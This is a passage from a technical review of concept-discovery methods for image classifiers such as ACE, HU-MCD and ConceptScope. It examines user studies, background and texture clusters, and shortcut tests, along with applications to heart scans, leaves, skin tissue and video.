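| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The similarity scores use word vectors to measure how close the names are in meaning. With 205 answers per method, the percentages correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct matches, so HU-MCD's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

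MCD's concepts were recognisable about as often as ACE's, but people confused them with each other. For example, several concepts of one class might all look like part of a dog. The study may have made this worse by having MCD produce at least five concepts per class, when it needed only 4.8 on average in its own experiments.

Choosing one group at random would score 20% on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that. But participants could choose up to three groups, or none. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right group, always choosing three at random would score 60%, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. The option to choose several groups probably doesn't explain HU-MCD's lead, since people have more reason to use it when the groups look alike, which would raise MCD's score most.

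The study also left out the methods that had done best in earlier tests of this kind. In the similar task by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, people matched NMF's concepts for ResNet50 about as well as people matched HU-MCD's here, and NMF uses no segmentation model. The two results are only roughly comparable because the participants, classes and rules differed. The study shows that HU-MCD is easier to understand than ACE and MCD, but not whether it is easier to understand than simpler alternatives.

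### Why ACE scored 43% here and 99% in 2019

In the 2019 test, people could find the odd one out by noticing that the other five images looked alike, without knowing what the concept was or how it differed from the class's other concepts. The 2025 task required participants to tell those concepts apart.

Suppose the five groups are wavy sea, calm sea, shiny sea, a ship's hull and the sky. Someone who recognises the sea but can't tell its three kinds apart gets all the hull and sky questions right and a third of the sea questions, which is 60% overall. The same person would find a piece of hull among five patches of calm sea every time.

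Unlike the odd-one-out test, the 2025 task also tests how well the method assigns a new region to a concept. If it assigns a patch of hull to "calm sea", a person who sees a hull will be marked wrong. ACE's 43% therefore reflects both confusing concepts and assignment errors. The networks also differed, so we can't say how much of the gap each cause explains.

### Deletion and insertion

To test the importance scores, the HU-MCD researchers hid or revealed concepts in 500 validation photos, 50 from each of ten classes, and measured how accuracy changed with the share of hidden pixels. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD on both tests, although its lead over MCD narrowed and in places disappeared when concepts were revealed (insertion). The researchers published curves without numbers, so the size of the differences is hard to state.

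HU-MCD and MCD ranked the concepts separately for each photo, whereas ACE used one TCAV ranking for the whole class. This puts ACE at a disadvantage whenever a photo is unusual. That is a real limitation of ACE, but it means the test compares ranking methods as well as concepts.

Accuracy can also fall steeply because a single concept covers the whole object. The MCD researchers point out that this causes the steepest possible fall, but such a concept would give a user no more information than an ordinary saliency map. In their deletion test, this happened with PCA and with a version of MCD whose subspaces had to be perpendicular, where accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. Standard MCD instead separated a golden retriever's head from its fur.

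HU-MCD's concepts include whole objects as well as parts, and SAM outlines objects accurately, so hiding a whole-object concept removes the object and little of the background. Part of HU-MCD's advantage on deletion may therefore come from better outlines rather than a better account of what the network uses.

### What the segments leave out

HU-MCD differs from ACE in its segments, masking, clustering, concept representation and importance scores. The researchers say its concepts are easier to tell apart because of SAM, which is plausible, but they did not test SAM's effect separately. Running ACE's k-means on SAM's segments, or HU-MCD on superpixels, would show how much SAM contributes.

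The ten classes, which include zebras, airliners and container ships, are also very different from one another, so a network can probably tell them apart by large, easily named parts. Separating two species of fox may depend on subtler patterns, and the researchers suggest testing more fine-grained classes.

The relevance scores work only in layers followed entirely by linear operations. In ResNets, Inception networks and some vision transformers, only the last layer meets this condition, and different concepts of a class tend to merge there. For earlier layers, the researchers suggest approximating the rest of the network with a linear model, but the sums would then no longer be exact.

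The most basic problem is that SAM has no connection to the classifier. According to the HU-MCD researchers, its segments are easy to interpret because it learned from masks annotated by people. It therefore tends to outline things that people have names for. If a network relies on the contrast along the edge of a crack, or on a faint pattern across the whole photo, SAM may never produce a matching segment. Vielhaben and colleagues' objection to superpixels applies here too, perhaps more strongly, since superpixels aren't biased towards nameable objects. A high rate of recognisable concepts may therefore partly reflect how SAM segments images rather than what the classifier uses.

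In *ConceptScope*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that HU-MCD finds objects and backgrounds, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. Their own method distinguishes commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and also separates landing planes from flying ones.

They give only examples of this weakness and no measured comparison, but there are good reasons to expect it. SAM's segments, like ACE's, can't separate a colour from a shape in the same pixels. And a subspace is meant to hold the variation within a concept, so two types of aircraft can easily end up in the same one. Their other complaint, that HU-MCD has no formal way to relate a concept to a class, seems mistaken, since the relevance scores do this.

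ConceptScope uses a sparse autoencoder instead of segments. Choi and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the 1.28 million ImageNet training photos, using activations from CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text. The autoencoder describes each small square of a photo with 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once, so the same square can count as both "striped" and "fabric". After they removed features that were too weak or too common, 3,103 remained. A language model named each remaining feature from the five images that activated it most strongly, which cost about $7 for all of them.

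To check the features, they chose the best-matching feature for each label in six datasets and measured how well it predicted the label on new images. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a method based on written captions. The score was 0.83 for objects but only 0.57 for textures, so textures are difficult for this approach too. The features also locate concepts only on a 16 × 16 grid, and they are less accurate for small objects, where SAM's outlines would be much sharper.

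The larger difference from ACE and HU-MCD is that ConceptScope describes a dataset, as CLIP represents it, rather than a particular classifier. It can reveal that most photos of leatherback turtles include a beach, but not whether a given ResNet50 uses the beach. Choi and colleagues approach that question indirectly, by grouping test photos by how strongly the typical features of the class and its usual surroundings were present. The 34 ImageNet models they tested tended to be least accurate when both were weak. Such photos may be harder to classify for other reasons, so this is limited evidence about what any one model relies on. Training the autoencoder on the classifier's own activations would address the question more directly, but for the last layer of a ResNet50 the maps would be even coarser, with only 7 × 7 positions.

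## Why do background and texture clusters appear, and what do they mean?

A beach can appear in most photos of leatherback turtles without a classifier using it to identify the turtles. The same problem arises with ACE's clusters of asphalt under police vans and sea around ships. The way ACE cuts up photos makes such clusters likely for almost any network, so finding one is weak evidence that the network relies on that background.

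### Area and segment counts

SLIC starts from evenly spaced centres, so its superpixels are roughly similar in size, and a region's share of the segments is close to its share of the picture. If background fills 70% of a photo, it supplies about 100 of the photo's 145 segments, while a wheel that covers 2% supplies about three. If that photo is typical of the class, about 5,000 of the 7,250 segments are background.

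If all 25 clusters were the same size, 17 or 18 of them would show background. But k-means doesn't make clusters equal in size, so a plain sky might fit into one large cluster while a mixture of trees, walls and parked cars takes up ten. The number of background clusters depends on both the area and the variety of the background. The network affects where the segments lie in activation space, but the number of segments is the same for every network, even an untrained one.

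Texture clusters are also more likely because most segments are small. The finest cut supplies 80 of the 145 segments (55%), and in Inception-V3's 299 × 299 pixel input images, these average about 33 × 33 pixels. A segment of that size can show paint, fur or gravel, but rarely the outline of a van. The coarsest cut, which is most likely to capture a whole object, supplies only 10% of the segments.

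Texture clusters also tend to look convincing. Forty segments of asphalt resemble each other more than forty heads seen from different angles do, so people will probably find the asphalt more coherent, whether or not the network uses it.

ACE's filter removes rare backgrounds and keeps common ones. If asphalt covers a fifth of each police van photo, it supplies about 1,450 segments, and 100 are enough to pass the filter. After that, only the TCAV score can move asphalt down the list of concepts.

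In Posada-Moreno and colleagues' experiments on cracked concrete, 80% of ACE's concepts showed ordinary concrete. Methods without superpixels can have a similar problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a model that learned its own concepts from dashboard-camera images during training. Background features dominated these concepts, and the model ignored more important features such as red lights.

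### Texture bias in ImageNet networks

The networks themselves may also favour texture. Ghorbani and colleagues cite evidence of this bias from Geirhos and colleagues (2018), who also found that a stronger shape bias made convolutional networks more accurate and robust. The architecture therefore did not make texture bias unavoidable.

ACE can't provide independent evidence for this bias toward texture, because its small segments would produce clusters of fur and asphalt even for a network that relied entirely on outlines. The stitching test doesn't settle the question either, because its images contain no intact animals. A direct test needs images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

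The 2018 result also may not hold for later models. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, traced how a vision transformer from CLIP processed a photo of a school bus. Early layers had features for colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid". Later layers had features for wheels and windows, then for "working vehicle" and "school bus". A single photo doesn't measure texture bias, but it illustrates that a network can represent textures on the way to recognising objects. A texture cluster from an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the final decision depends on texture.

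### Three readings of a background cluster

Suppose ACE returns a cluster of sea for a class of ships. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Reliance.** The network uses the sea as evidence for a ship.
- **Mere frequency.** The sea is in most of the photos, but the network's prediction hardly depends on it.
- **Artefact.** The cluster or its score results from how ACE prepares the segments. For example, pieces of calm sea, sky and white paint all become faint patterns in a grey frame, and the network may give them similar activations because there is little else to respond to.

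Three kinds of test can help to tell these apart:

| Test | Reliance | Mere frequency | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sea and keep the ship | The ship score falls with any fill colour | The score hardly changes | The result depends on the fill colour |
| Paste the ship onto a road | The ship score falls | The score hardly changes | The score hardly changes, even if the sea's TCAV score is high |
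| Compare with two other networks, one trained to use the sea and one trained not to | The sea's TCAV score is close to that in the first network | It is close to that in the second | The sea scores about the same in both |

In the artefact column, the network doesn't use the sea at all. More than one explanation can apply, since a network may rely on the sea while ACE's grey filling also distorts the score.

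Each test needs a control. Hiding the sea leaves a ship-shaped region, which may make the ship easier to recognise. Pasting creates unnatural edges, so we should also paste the ship onto a different photo of the sea and compare the results.

Ghorbani and colleagues define a concept as important if the network needs it for a correct prediction. They add that the object is necessary, whereas the background colour is not. We would like networks to behave this way, but if a network does need the background colour, then that colour is important by the same definition.

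### Networks with a known shortcut

Kim and colleagues' caption experiment used known shortcuts to test TCAV with hand-picked concepts. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, ran a similar test with discovered concepts. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the type of bird, so a network could learn to use the background instead of the bird.

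They trained a ResNet-18 on these images, cut photos into square patches, and used non-negative matrix factorization to find ten concepts per class. To identify background concepts, they measured how much of each concept's most typical patches lay outside the bird, and they reliably found a concept dominated by background.

This alone doesn't show that the network relies on the background. Many patches contain mostly background, so the factorization might find a background concept in any network. The better comparison used coloured handwritten digits. Networks trained on digits whose colour predicted the label had a concept for colour, while networks trained without this shortcut had none. Area can't explain this difference, because the colour and the digit occupy the same pixels.

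Vitry and colleagues also developed a score for finding shortcuts without labels for the background. For each misclassified image, they shift the activations slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then check which concepts this switches on or off. If the network relies on the sea to recognise waterbirds, the shift should add "sea" to the waterbirds it missed and remove "sea" from the landbirds it mistook for waterbirds. The score is

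S = ½ (E_missed + E_false)

E_missed is the share of missed images where the shift turns the concept on, minus the share where it turns the concept off. E_false is the share of false alarms where the shift turns the concept off, minus the share where it turns the concept on. For example, if the shift adds "sea" to 60 of 100 missed waterbirds and removes it from 70 of 100 false alarms, with no changes the other way, then S = (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65.

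On Waterbirds, the typical patches of concepts scoring above 0.55 were on average more than 80% background. Vitry and colleagues then suppressed the highest-scoring concepts in the activations, without retraining. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by up to 17.9 percentage points. This form of deletion needs no grey filling, and the gain is good evidence that the network had relied on these concepts.

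In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the shortcut. Suppressing concepts raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 10.4 points, but the suppressed concepts correlated only weakly with gender, at 0.16 on average compared with 0.12 for other concepts. On Waterbirds, the corresponding correlations with the background were 0.39 and 0.15. A direction can therefore contribute to a shortcut without closely matching the attribute that people identify as the shortcut.

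*S²COPE* (2026) uses skin photos in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. A learned generator produced descriptions such as "green circular patch" without being told about the patches. The researchers then inserted a patch into photos of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised correctly. The classifier misclassified 74.9% of the altered photos, which is strong evidence that it relied on the patches.

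Removing training photos with such concepts and retraining part of the classifier lowered this figure to 59.9%, so the patch still changed most of the predictions. The filter found only 83.4% of the photos with patches, so some examples of the shortcut remained in the training data. The retraining also left the underlying vision-language model unchanged.

Neither study clustered superpixels, so they show that the tests are practical rather than that ACE would pass them.

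### Frequency and use

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that frequency is a poor guide to use. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which describes a transformer's computations with features of which only a few are active at once. Its weights show how strongly one feature can affect another in a later layer. For 50 random ImageNet classes, the researchers replaced the activations of ten features with their averages and measured the accuracy:

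| How they chose the ten features | CLIP | DINO | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| At random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| How often features are active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Strength of the connection | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Replacing features chosen by frequency alone reduced accuracy much less than replacing those chosen by both frequency and the strength of the connection. So features can often occur together without mattering much to the prediction, which must be possible if frequency alone can explain a cluster. Small differences in the table mean little, since replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06. Chen and colleagues propose comparing frequency with connection strength to find shortcuts automatically.

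### When the score is the artefact

On the cracked concrete photos, ACE scored most crack concepts close to 0, although cracks were the only significant difference between the classes. Nearly half of all its concepts scored exactly 0, and none scored above 0.61.

If a pattern the network almost certainly uses can score near 0, a low score for a background doesn't prove the network ignores it. A simple check would be to prepare the same segments in several ways, for example with different fill colours or layer masking, and see whether the clusters and scores stay the same.

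### Replacing the background

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) systematically replaced image backgrounds to test whether a concept vector can locate an object. They studied supervised concepts, for which people had already outlined the objects, rather than discovered clusters. They did not test whether the network classifies the photo correctly.

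The researchers learned a vector for each of 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNet, in seven networks including convolutional networks and transformers. They used the inner product of this vector with the activations at each position in a layer to predict whether the concept was present there. They then pasted the objects onto new scenes and measured how well the predicted region matched the true outline, dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover.

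These are some of the changes relative to arbitrary backgrounds, in per cent, averaged over the seven networks:

| Object | Water | Field | Indoors | Road | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container ship | +11.7 | +17.3 | −14.7 | −4.3 | −26.6 |
| Grand piano | +1.6 | +6.4 | −13.6 | −6.2 | −23.9 |
| Red fox | +3.7 | +3.5 | −10.0 | −0.9 | −15.4 |
| Street sign | +9.1 | +9.5 | −12.9 | −9.7 | −19.7 |
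| Cat | −1.1 | −1.9 | +8.4 | +2.1 | −0.3 |

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that the vectors often rely on the background, and warn that this could make animals harder to detect on roads. This warning seems overstated for the red fox, whose result on roads is only 0.9% below its average. With another way of learning the vector, the drop is 2.4%.

Clutter explains much of the table better than shortcuts do. Grand pianos do better in fields, where they rarely stand, and worse indoors. Ships also gain more from fields than from water. Fields and open water are plain, while rooms and machinery contain many edges and textures that can falsely match the object's vector. Cats fit the shortcut explanation better because they gain indoors and lose slightly in fields.

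Some backgrounds may also contain the concept itself. The result for potted plants falls by 16.5% in gardens, where the vector may correctly respond to plants other than the pasted one. Schwalbe and colleagues removed backgrounds in which a classifier recognised the object, but acknowledge that this filter makes mistakes.

In a second experiment, they learned the vectors from objects on random backgrounds to help separate bias from the example photos from bias in the network. Better performance on new backgrounds would mean the original photos caused at least part of the bias, while any remaining weakness might come from the network. The new vectors did better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photos. One new background per photo was enough, and using up to 32 brought no clear further benefit.

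ACE avoids part of this problem because it cuts the examples out of their surroundings. A tyre segment is surrounded by grey instead of asphalt, unless the superpixel crosses the edge of the tyre. Methods that take activations from whole photos, such as ICE and MCD, are probably more affected. Each position in a late layer depends on a large area of the photo, so a "tyre" vector can easily include information about the road.

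Class predictions can depend on the background too. Schwalbe and colleagues cite work by Janousková and colleagues (2024) on recognising fungi, in which models often used the material the fungus was growing on.

### Asphalt, sea, jerseys, grass and hands

The asphalt under police vans most likely forms a cluster just because it is so common. It appears in almost every photo and has a low TCAV score. But given the results for concrete, the score alone isn't enough to confirm this explanation, and Ghorbani and colleagues don't report a test in which they hid only the asphalt.

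The three kinds of sea all had similarly high scores, which suggests that the network relies on the sea. But these scores aren't independent evidence. The segments look alike, go through the same preparation and are compared with the same kind of random images, so an artefact would probably affect all three. Pasting the ships onto land would show whether the network relies on the sea, and pasting them onto each kind of sea would show whether the kind matters.

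For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photos and found jerseys in 48, which explains why a cluster formed and how the network could have learned the association. There is stronger evidence that the network relies on jerseys than on the sea, because some stitched images of jerseys were enough for it to predict "basketball", but this doesn't show that it needs them. Two photos without jerseys are too few to test its reliance on them, but researchers could replace the jerseys with ordinary clothes, or show the network players in similar jerseys from another sport.

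Yeh and colleagues found that a grass concept was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and attributed this to all three living in prairies. Grass doesn't distinguish these animals from each other, but it can help a classifier rule out others, such as whales.

The ConceptSHAP value behind this finding doesn't prove that the network relies on the background either, because the map g from concept scores to activations is trained to produce correct labels. If many rabbit photos contain grass, g can learn to produce rabbit-like activations whenever the grass score is high. The rest of the network then predicts "rabbit", and grass receives credit even if it would never have had this effect in the original network. A more direct test would be to paste rabbits onto sand and check whether the network still recognizes them.

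In photos of tailed frogs, HU-MCD found a concept of human hands, probably because people often hold these small frogs for the camera. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* describes this as a sign of a spurious correlation. Hands and tailed frogs plausibly do appear together in the photos, but the paper reports no separate test of whether the network relies on the hands. Its general deletion test used only concepts present in at least 75% of the images, so it may not have included hands. One could test for this reliance by removing the hand from a photo of a frog, or by showing the network a hand holding a different animal.

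### Foreground masks

The simplest remedy is to use a foreground mask to discard all segments outside the object. This would remove the asphalt from the police van list, but also the sea, the grass, the hands and, for basketball, the jerseys, before anyone could find out whether the network uses them. Foreground masks are useful for studying how a network represents an object, but unsuitable for finding shortcuts.

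Using a trained segmentation model is a compromise. HU-MCD keeps the background, but SAM may outline a whole lawn as one segment where SLIC would produce about 100, so large regions have much less of an advantage in the clustering.

However, the mask of a lawn around a van has a van-shaped hole in it, so the network may detect a van's outline in a cluster that looks like grass to a person. HU-MCD therefore shrinks large masks so that they don't follow the object's edge exactly. For ResNet50, it shrinks them by seven pixels, the width of the first filter. That removes the fine detail of the outline, but a large van would probably still leave a recognisable hole.

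### Saliency filters

SPACE uses Grad-CAM to discard the least important patches before clustering. In principle, this is better than a foreground mask because it should remove backgrounds the network doesn't use and keep those it does. In the factory photos, for example, it discarded the plain concrete but kept the letters that revealed the different mould.

The filter can still hide a background whose influence is spread over a large area. Suppose SPACE divides a photo of a ship into 25 patches. Twelve show sea, with an importance of 0.4 each, and three show the hull, with 0.9 each. The sea contributes 4.8 in total and the hull only 2.7. But SPACE keeps only the top 10% of patches, which is two or three here, so the user would see patches of the hull and none of the sea.

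Grad-CAM can also hide evidence against a class. It highlights regions that raise the class score, so a background that lowers the score is likely to be missing from its heatmap. ACE would at least list that background at the bottom of its ranking.

### Merging duplicates

Merging the three kinds of sea into a single "sea" concept would make the list shorter and easier to read. It would also hide any real difference between them, for example if calm sea raised the score for a liner and wavy sea raised it for a lifeboat.

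Yeh and colleagues' cutoff for duplicates, an inner product of 0.95, would not work for ACE's CAVs, because SVM-trained CAVs vary so much with the choice of random images that even a concept and an exact copy of it could count as different.

A more suitable threshold would come from the data. One could split the examples of calm sea into two halves, learn a CAV from each against the same random images, and measure how similar the two CAVs are. If the CAVs for calm and wavy sea are about that similar, merging the two clusters loses little. If they are much less similar, it is safer to show the clusters under one heading but keep their scores separate.

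## What has the method revealed in practice?

Researchers have applied ACE to heart scans, leaves, skin tissue and videos. In most of these studies they named the clusters by looking at them, which doesn't show that the network uses what the names describe. Independent confirmation is rare, but in the SPACE study of metal castings it came from an expert who knew about the second mould.

### Heart scans

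In *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI*, Janik, Dodd and colleagues (2021) applied ACE, under the name D-TCAV, to a network that labels every pixel of a heart scan as left ventricle, right ventricle, heart muscle or background. The scans came from 100 patients in five equal groups, one healthy and four with different heart conditions. Janik and colleagues wanted to know whether the network's concepts reflected these conditions.

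The heart fills only about 10% of a scan, so the researchers first cropped each image around it, using outlines drawn by experts. SLIC then divided the crop into at most five superpixels, using only brightness and position. The researchers enlarged the superpixels, took their activations from the network's middle layer, reduced the number of dimensions and ran k-means with 65 clusters.

A version of ACE's filter selected 18 of these clusters, but only 8 (44%) got a significant TCAV score. Of the 47 clusters that the filter rejected, 25 (53%) got a significant score, so the filter was no better than random selection at finding clusters with significant scores. Janik and colleagues still consider the filter useful for removing clusters that come from a single patient.

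Several clusters looked like parts of the heart, but their scores differed between the patient groups by only about 0.03 on average. The largest gap was for a cluster that partly showed the right ventricle. It scored 0.49 for patients with a past heart attack and 0.23 for those with thickened heart muscle.

Janik and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to outline anatomy doesn't learn the conditions directly. This is plausible, but their procedure would probably have hidden the conditions even if the network had learned them. Three of the four involve size (an enlarged left ventricle, an enlarged right ventricle and a thickened wall), and enlarging every superpixel to the same size removes most of that information. Ghorbani and colleagues had warned that their results apply only to concepts that exist as groups of pixels, which excludes the thickness of a wall.

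Janik and colleagues describe a radiologist's assessment as the final step of their method, but they report no results from it and conclude that the concepts still need clinical validation.

### Plant diseases

In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024), Amara, König-Ries and Samuel kept closer to the original method. They took Inception-V3, already trained on ImageNet, retrained it on PlantVillage, a collection of about 54,000 leaf photos in 38 classes, and ran ACE with the usual three resolutions. The network was 95% accurate on test photos.

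For diseased leaves, the high-scoring concepts showed spots, blotches and discoloured areas. For black rot, the diseased areas scored higher than the healthy parts of the same leaves. For healthy leaves, concepts showing veins scored 1.0. Amara and colleagues consider this a good sign because botanists also use veins to identify plants. But PlantVillage has only one blueberry class, "healthy", so a network can classify blueberry leaves correctly just by recognising the species. We therefore can't learn from the blueberry vein concept how the network recognises health.

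Other clusters suggested problems with the photos. The apple scab photos had a light purple background and the spider mite photos a grey-brown one, and both backgrounds appeared among the concepts. Shadows beside the leaves also formed concepts, and Amara and colleagues worry that the network may confuse them with dark disease spots. In the classes the network recognised worst, the concepts with the highest scores mostly showed background.

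These suspicions are reasonable, but they rest on the researchers' own interpretation of the clusters, and none were tested. Photographing a scabbed apple leaf on a grey background, or pasting one onto it, would show whether the purple background matters. The evidence is also mixed, since healthy blueberry leaves are used as an example both of a class where the network ignores the background and of the shadow problem.

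Amara and colleagues recommend more varied backgrounds and better lighting. They did not collect new photos or retrain the network, so we don't know whether this would help.

### Skin tissue with planted biases

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) ran the strongest check of ACE in medicine, in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*. They deliberately built biases into small convolutional networks that classified 256 × 256 pixel tiles of stained skin tissue, so they knew what ACE should find.

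| Planted bias | What ACE showed |
|---|---|
| A red square in the corner of every cancerous tile | A cluster of red squares that counted towards "cancerous" |
| Melanoma slides from one dataset, other cancers from another | One significant concept, with all its segments from the melanoma dataset |
| Cancerous tiles half as likely to appear in training | Four of five concepts counted towards "not cancerous", compared with none for an unbiased network |
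| No training slides with reticular dermis, a deep layer of the skin | Five of six concepts counted towards "not cancerous", compared with one of five for an unbiased network |

A red square is obviously not a sign of cancer. The second bias was harder to spot because the segments looked like tissue. Sauter and colleagues confirmed it by listing the class of every segment.

The researchers could not tell the last two biases apart because the two produced such similar scores. They treat the many "not cancerous" concepts as a warning because pathologists diagnose this cancer from signs of disease, and healthy tissue in one place doesn't rule out cancer elsewhere. Someone without this knowledge, or without an unbiased network for comparison, could easily have missed the problem.

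There is also little evidence that the third bias harmed the network. The published accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of only ten tiles, of which the biased network got seven right and the unbiased one got eight.

Sauter and colleagues had to change several steps to get useful concepts at all:

- They kept the segments at their original size because the size of cells matters in diagnosis.
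- They clustered the activations of a fully connected layer near the output. In the convolutional layers, ACE had grouped segments by their position in the tile.
- They covered random parts of the training tiles with grey. Before this change, the networks treated the outline of a padded segment as a sign of cancer, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class.

The last change shows that grey padding can ruin ACE's results on a real task. It also means the remedy works only for networks that someone can still train.

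Each TCAV score was probably either 0 or 1, as it is for any layer followed only by the final weighted sum. One concept's scores averaged 0.91 over 100 runs with a standard deviation of 0.29, which is what 91 ones and 9 zeros would give. The scores therefore show which class a concept supports, but not how strongly.

ACE also revealed a possible problem that nobody had introduced deliberately. A network that separated melanoma from other skin cancers with 94% balanced accuracy seemed to rely on the tissue around the cell nuclei. The nuclei resembled those of immune cells, which can gather around both kinds of cancer. Sauter and colleagues say that relying on this tissue might be medically questionable, but they don't reach a conclusion.

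Asking more experts might not settle such a question. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), pathologists chose the five most important concepts for sets of tissue images, and their agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, or two to three of the five concepts. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) instead uses written descriptions of a disease as the standard, and a language model compares the generated explanations with them. For one type of breast cancer, half of the concepts in the explanation matched the description.

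Both of these studies express concepts in words rather than as clusters of segments. Discovering concepts without labels still seems unusual in this field. The 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes concept-based methods as requiring manually curated labels.

### Actions in videos

In a video, a segment can extend through time. *A Study of Actor and Action Semantic Retention in Video Supervoxel Segmentation* (2013) defines *supervoxels* as the video counterpart of superpixels. Supervoxels divide the pixels of all the frames into regions that don't overlap, and one supervoxel might cover a hand as it moves.

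Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, replaced ACE's superpixels with supervoxels at three resolutions and dropped those that were too similar to others. They studied two convolutional networks on ten classes of human actions. The table shows the accuracy in per cent:

| | r3d | i3d |
|---|---|---|
| Full videos | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Only the top five concepts shown | 46.7 | 61.9 |
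| Only five random concepts shown | 41.3 | 56.7 |
| Only the bottom five concepts shown | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| Top five removed | 24.4 | 41.9 |
| Five random concepts removed | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| Bottom five removed | 28.1 | 46.3 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that they found the concepts the networks focus on. But the bottom five concepts worked almost as well as the top five, so the ranking carries little information. When shown a single concept, i3d did slightly worse with the top one than with a random one. For the action "bending back", the top concepts showed the moving body and the bottom ones looked meaningless, but this is the researchers' interpretation of one class.

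In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) depart further from ACE. They run SLIC on a video transformer's activations instead of the pixels, so the regions follow the network's own representation through time. They then group these regions into concepts using a variant of matrix factorization that accepts negative activations.

They had a better standard than their own impressions, because one of their networks tracks objects that disappear behind or inside other objects, and its synthetic videos come with exact outlines. The overlap between the best-matching concept and the true outline was:

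| | Tracked object | Objects in front of it | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from random crops | 3.0% | 31.5% | 43.3% |
| Concepts from activation regions | 19.2% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| The network's trained output | 36.8% | 76.8% | 78.2% |

Kowal and colleagues used the true outlines to pick the best concept, which inflates the scores of both discovery methods. They also ran a stricter test with real videos and other networks. They used training videos to pick promising parts of each network, then used those parts to track objects in new videos. The overlap was 43% to 46%, and 67% to 68% after SAM refined the outlines. This confirms that the networks represent objects, but it doesn't show how much their predictions depend on those representations.

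Researchers measured each concept's importance by hiding thousands of random combinations of concepts, because a transformer's output hardly changes when a single one is missing. They used the same approach to rank attention heads, the parallel units in each transformer layer. Removing the least important third of the heads raised accuracy on six classes of spilling from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut the computation by a third.

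This is the only application that produced an improved model. However, the improvement specialises the model for six classes rather than correcting an error, and removing a head did not require understanding a concept.

### Browsing the clusters

Huang and colleagues built ConceptExplainer for people without expertise in neural networks. They ran ACE on 143 ImageNet classes and got 1,211 concepts, too many to read as a list, so the tool shows them as a map of hexagons with similar concepts grouped together. A second panel shows the classes and which ones the network confuses. In the centre, users can compare classes, look at the segments of each concept and see how concepts affect the prediction for a single photo.

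Ten people tried the tool for an average of 86 minutes. Nine were computer science students and one was a data analyst, and none had heard of concept-based explanations before. Nine participants gave the tool one of the two highest ratings for ease of understanding, and six did so for ease of use.

These ratings don't show whether people drew correct conclusions, and there was no other tool for comparison. Participants sometimes got stuck on concepts with no visible pattern, and some asked questions the tool could not answer, such as why the letters of "police" counted against "police van".

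The study did uncover a labeling error that anyone can check. A participant wondered why a concept for "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, showed tiger stripes. Some of the photos were of real tigers and had the wrong label. Another participant noticed this too. Huang and colleagues had also found that 11 images labeled "tiger cat" that GoogleNet classified as tigers all looked like tigers.

The odd concept helped expose an error in ImageNet, although the list of misclassified photos would have revealed it too. Huang and colleagues do not report correcting the labels or retraining the network.

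### Clusters as training labels

*Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (Rishabh Jain, 2023) uses ACE to build a new model instead of explaining an existing one. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts which concepts an image contains and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A user can correct a wrong concept and see how the predicted class changes. A *concept embedding model* works similarly but represents each concept by a vector, which can carry more information than a single value. Both normally need concept labels for every training image.

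ACEM gets these labels from clusters:

1. It runs ACE's segmentation and clustering on each class, usually with activations from GoogleNet. It skips the TCAV scores because the model to be explained doesn't exist yet.
2. It treats each cluster as a sphere in activation space, with a radius that reaches the farthest segment.
3. It merges similar concepts from different classes by running k-means on the centres.
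4. It labels an image with a concept if one of the image's segments falls inside the sphere, then trains a concept embedding model on these labels.

Jain tested it on sums of two handwritten digits and on 200 bird species. "Alignment" measures how well the learned concepts match the dataset's own labels:

| Model | Source of concept labels | Digits: accuracy | Digits: alignment | Birds: accuracy | Birds: alignment |
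|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 0.928 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Concept embedding model | Dataset | 0.953 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| ACEM | ACE clusters | 0.947 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Concept bottleneck model | Dataset | 0.931 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
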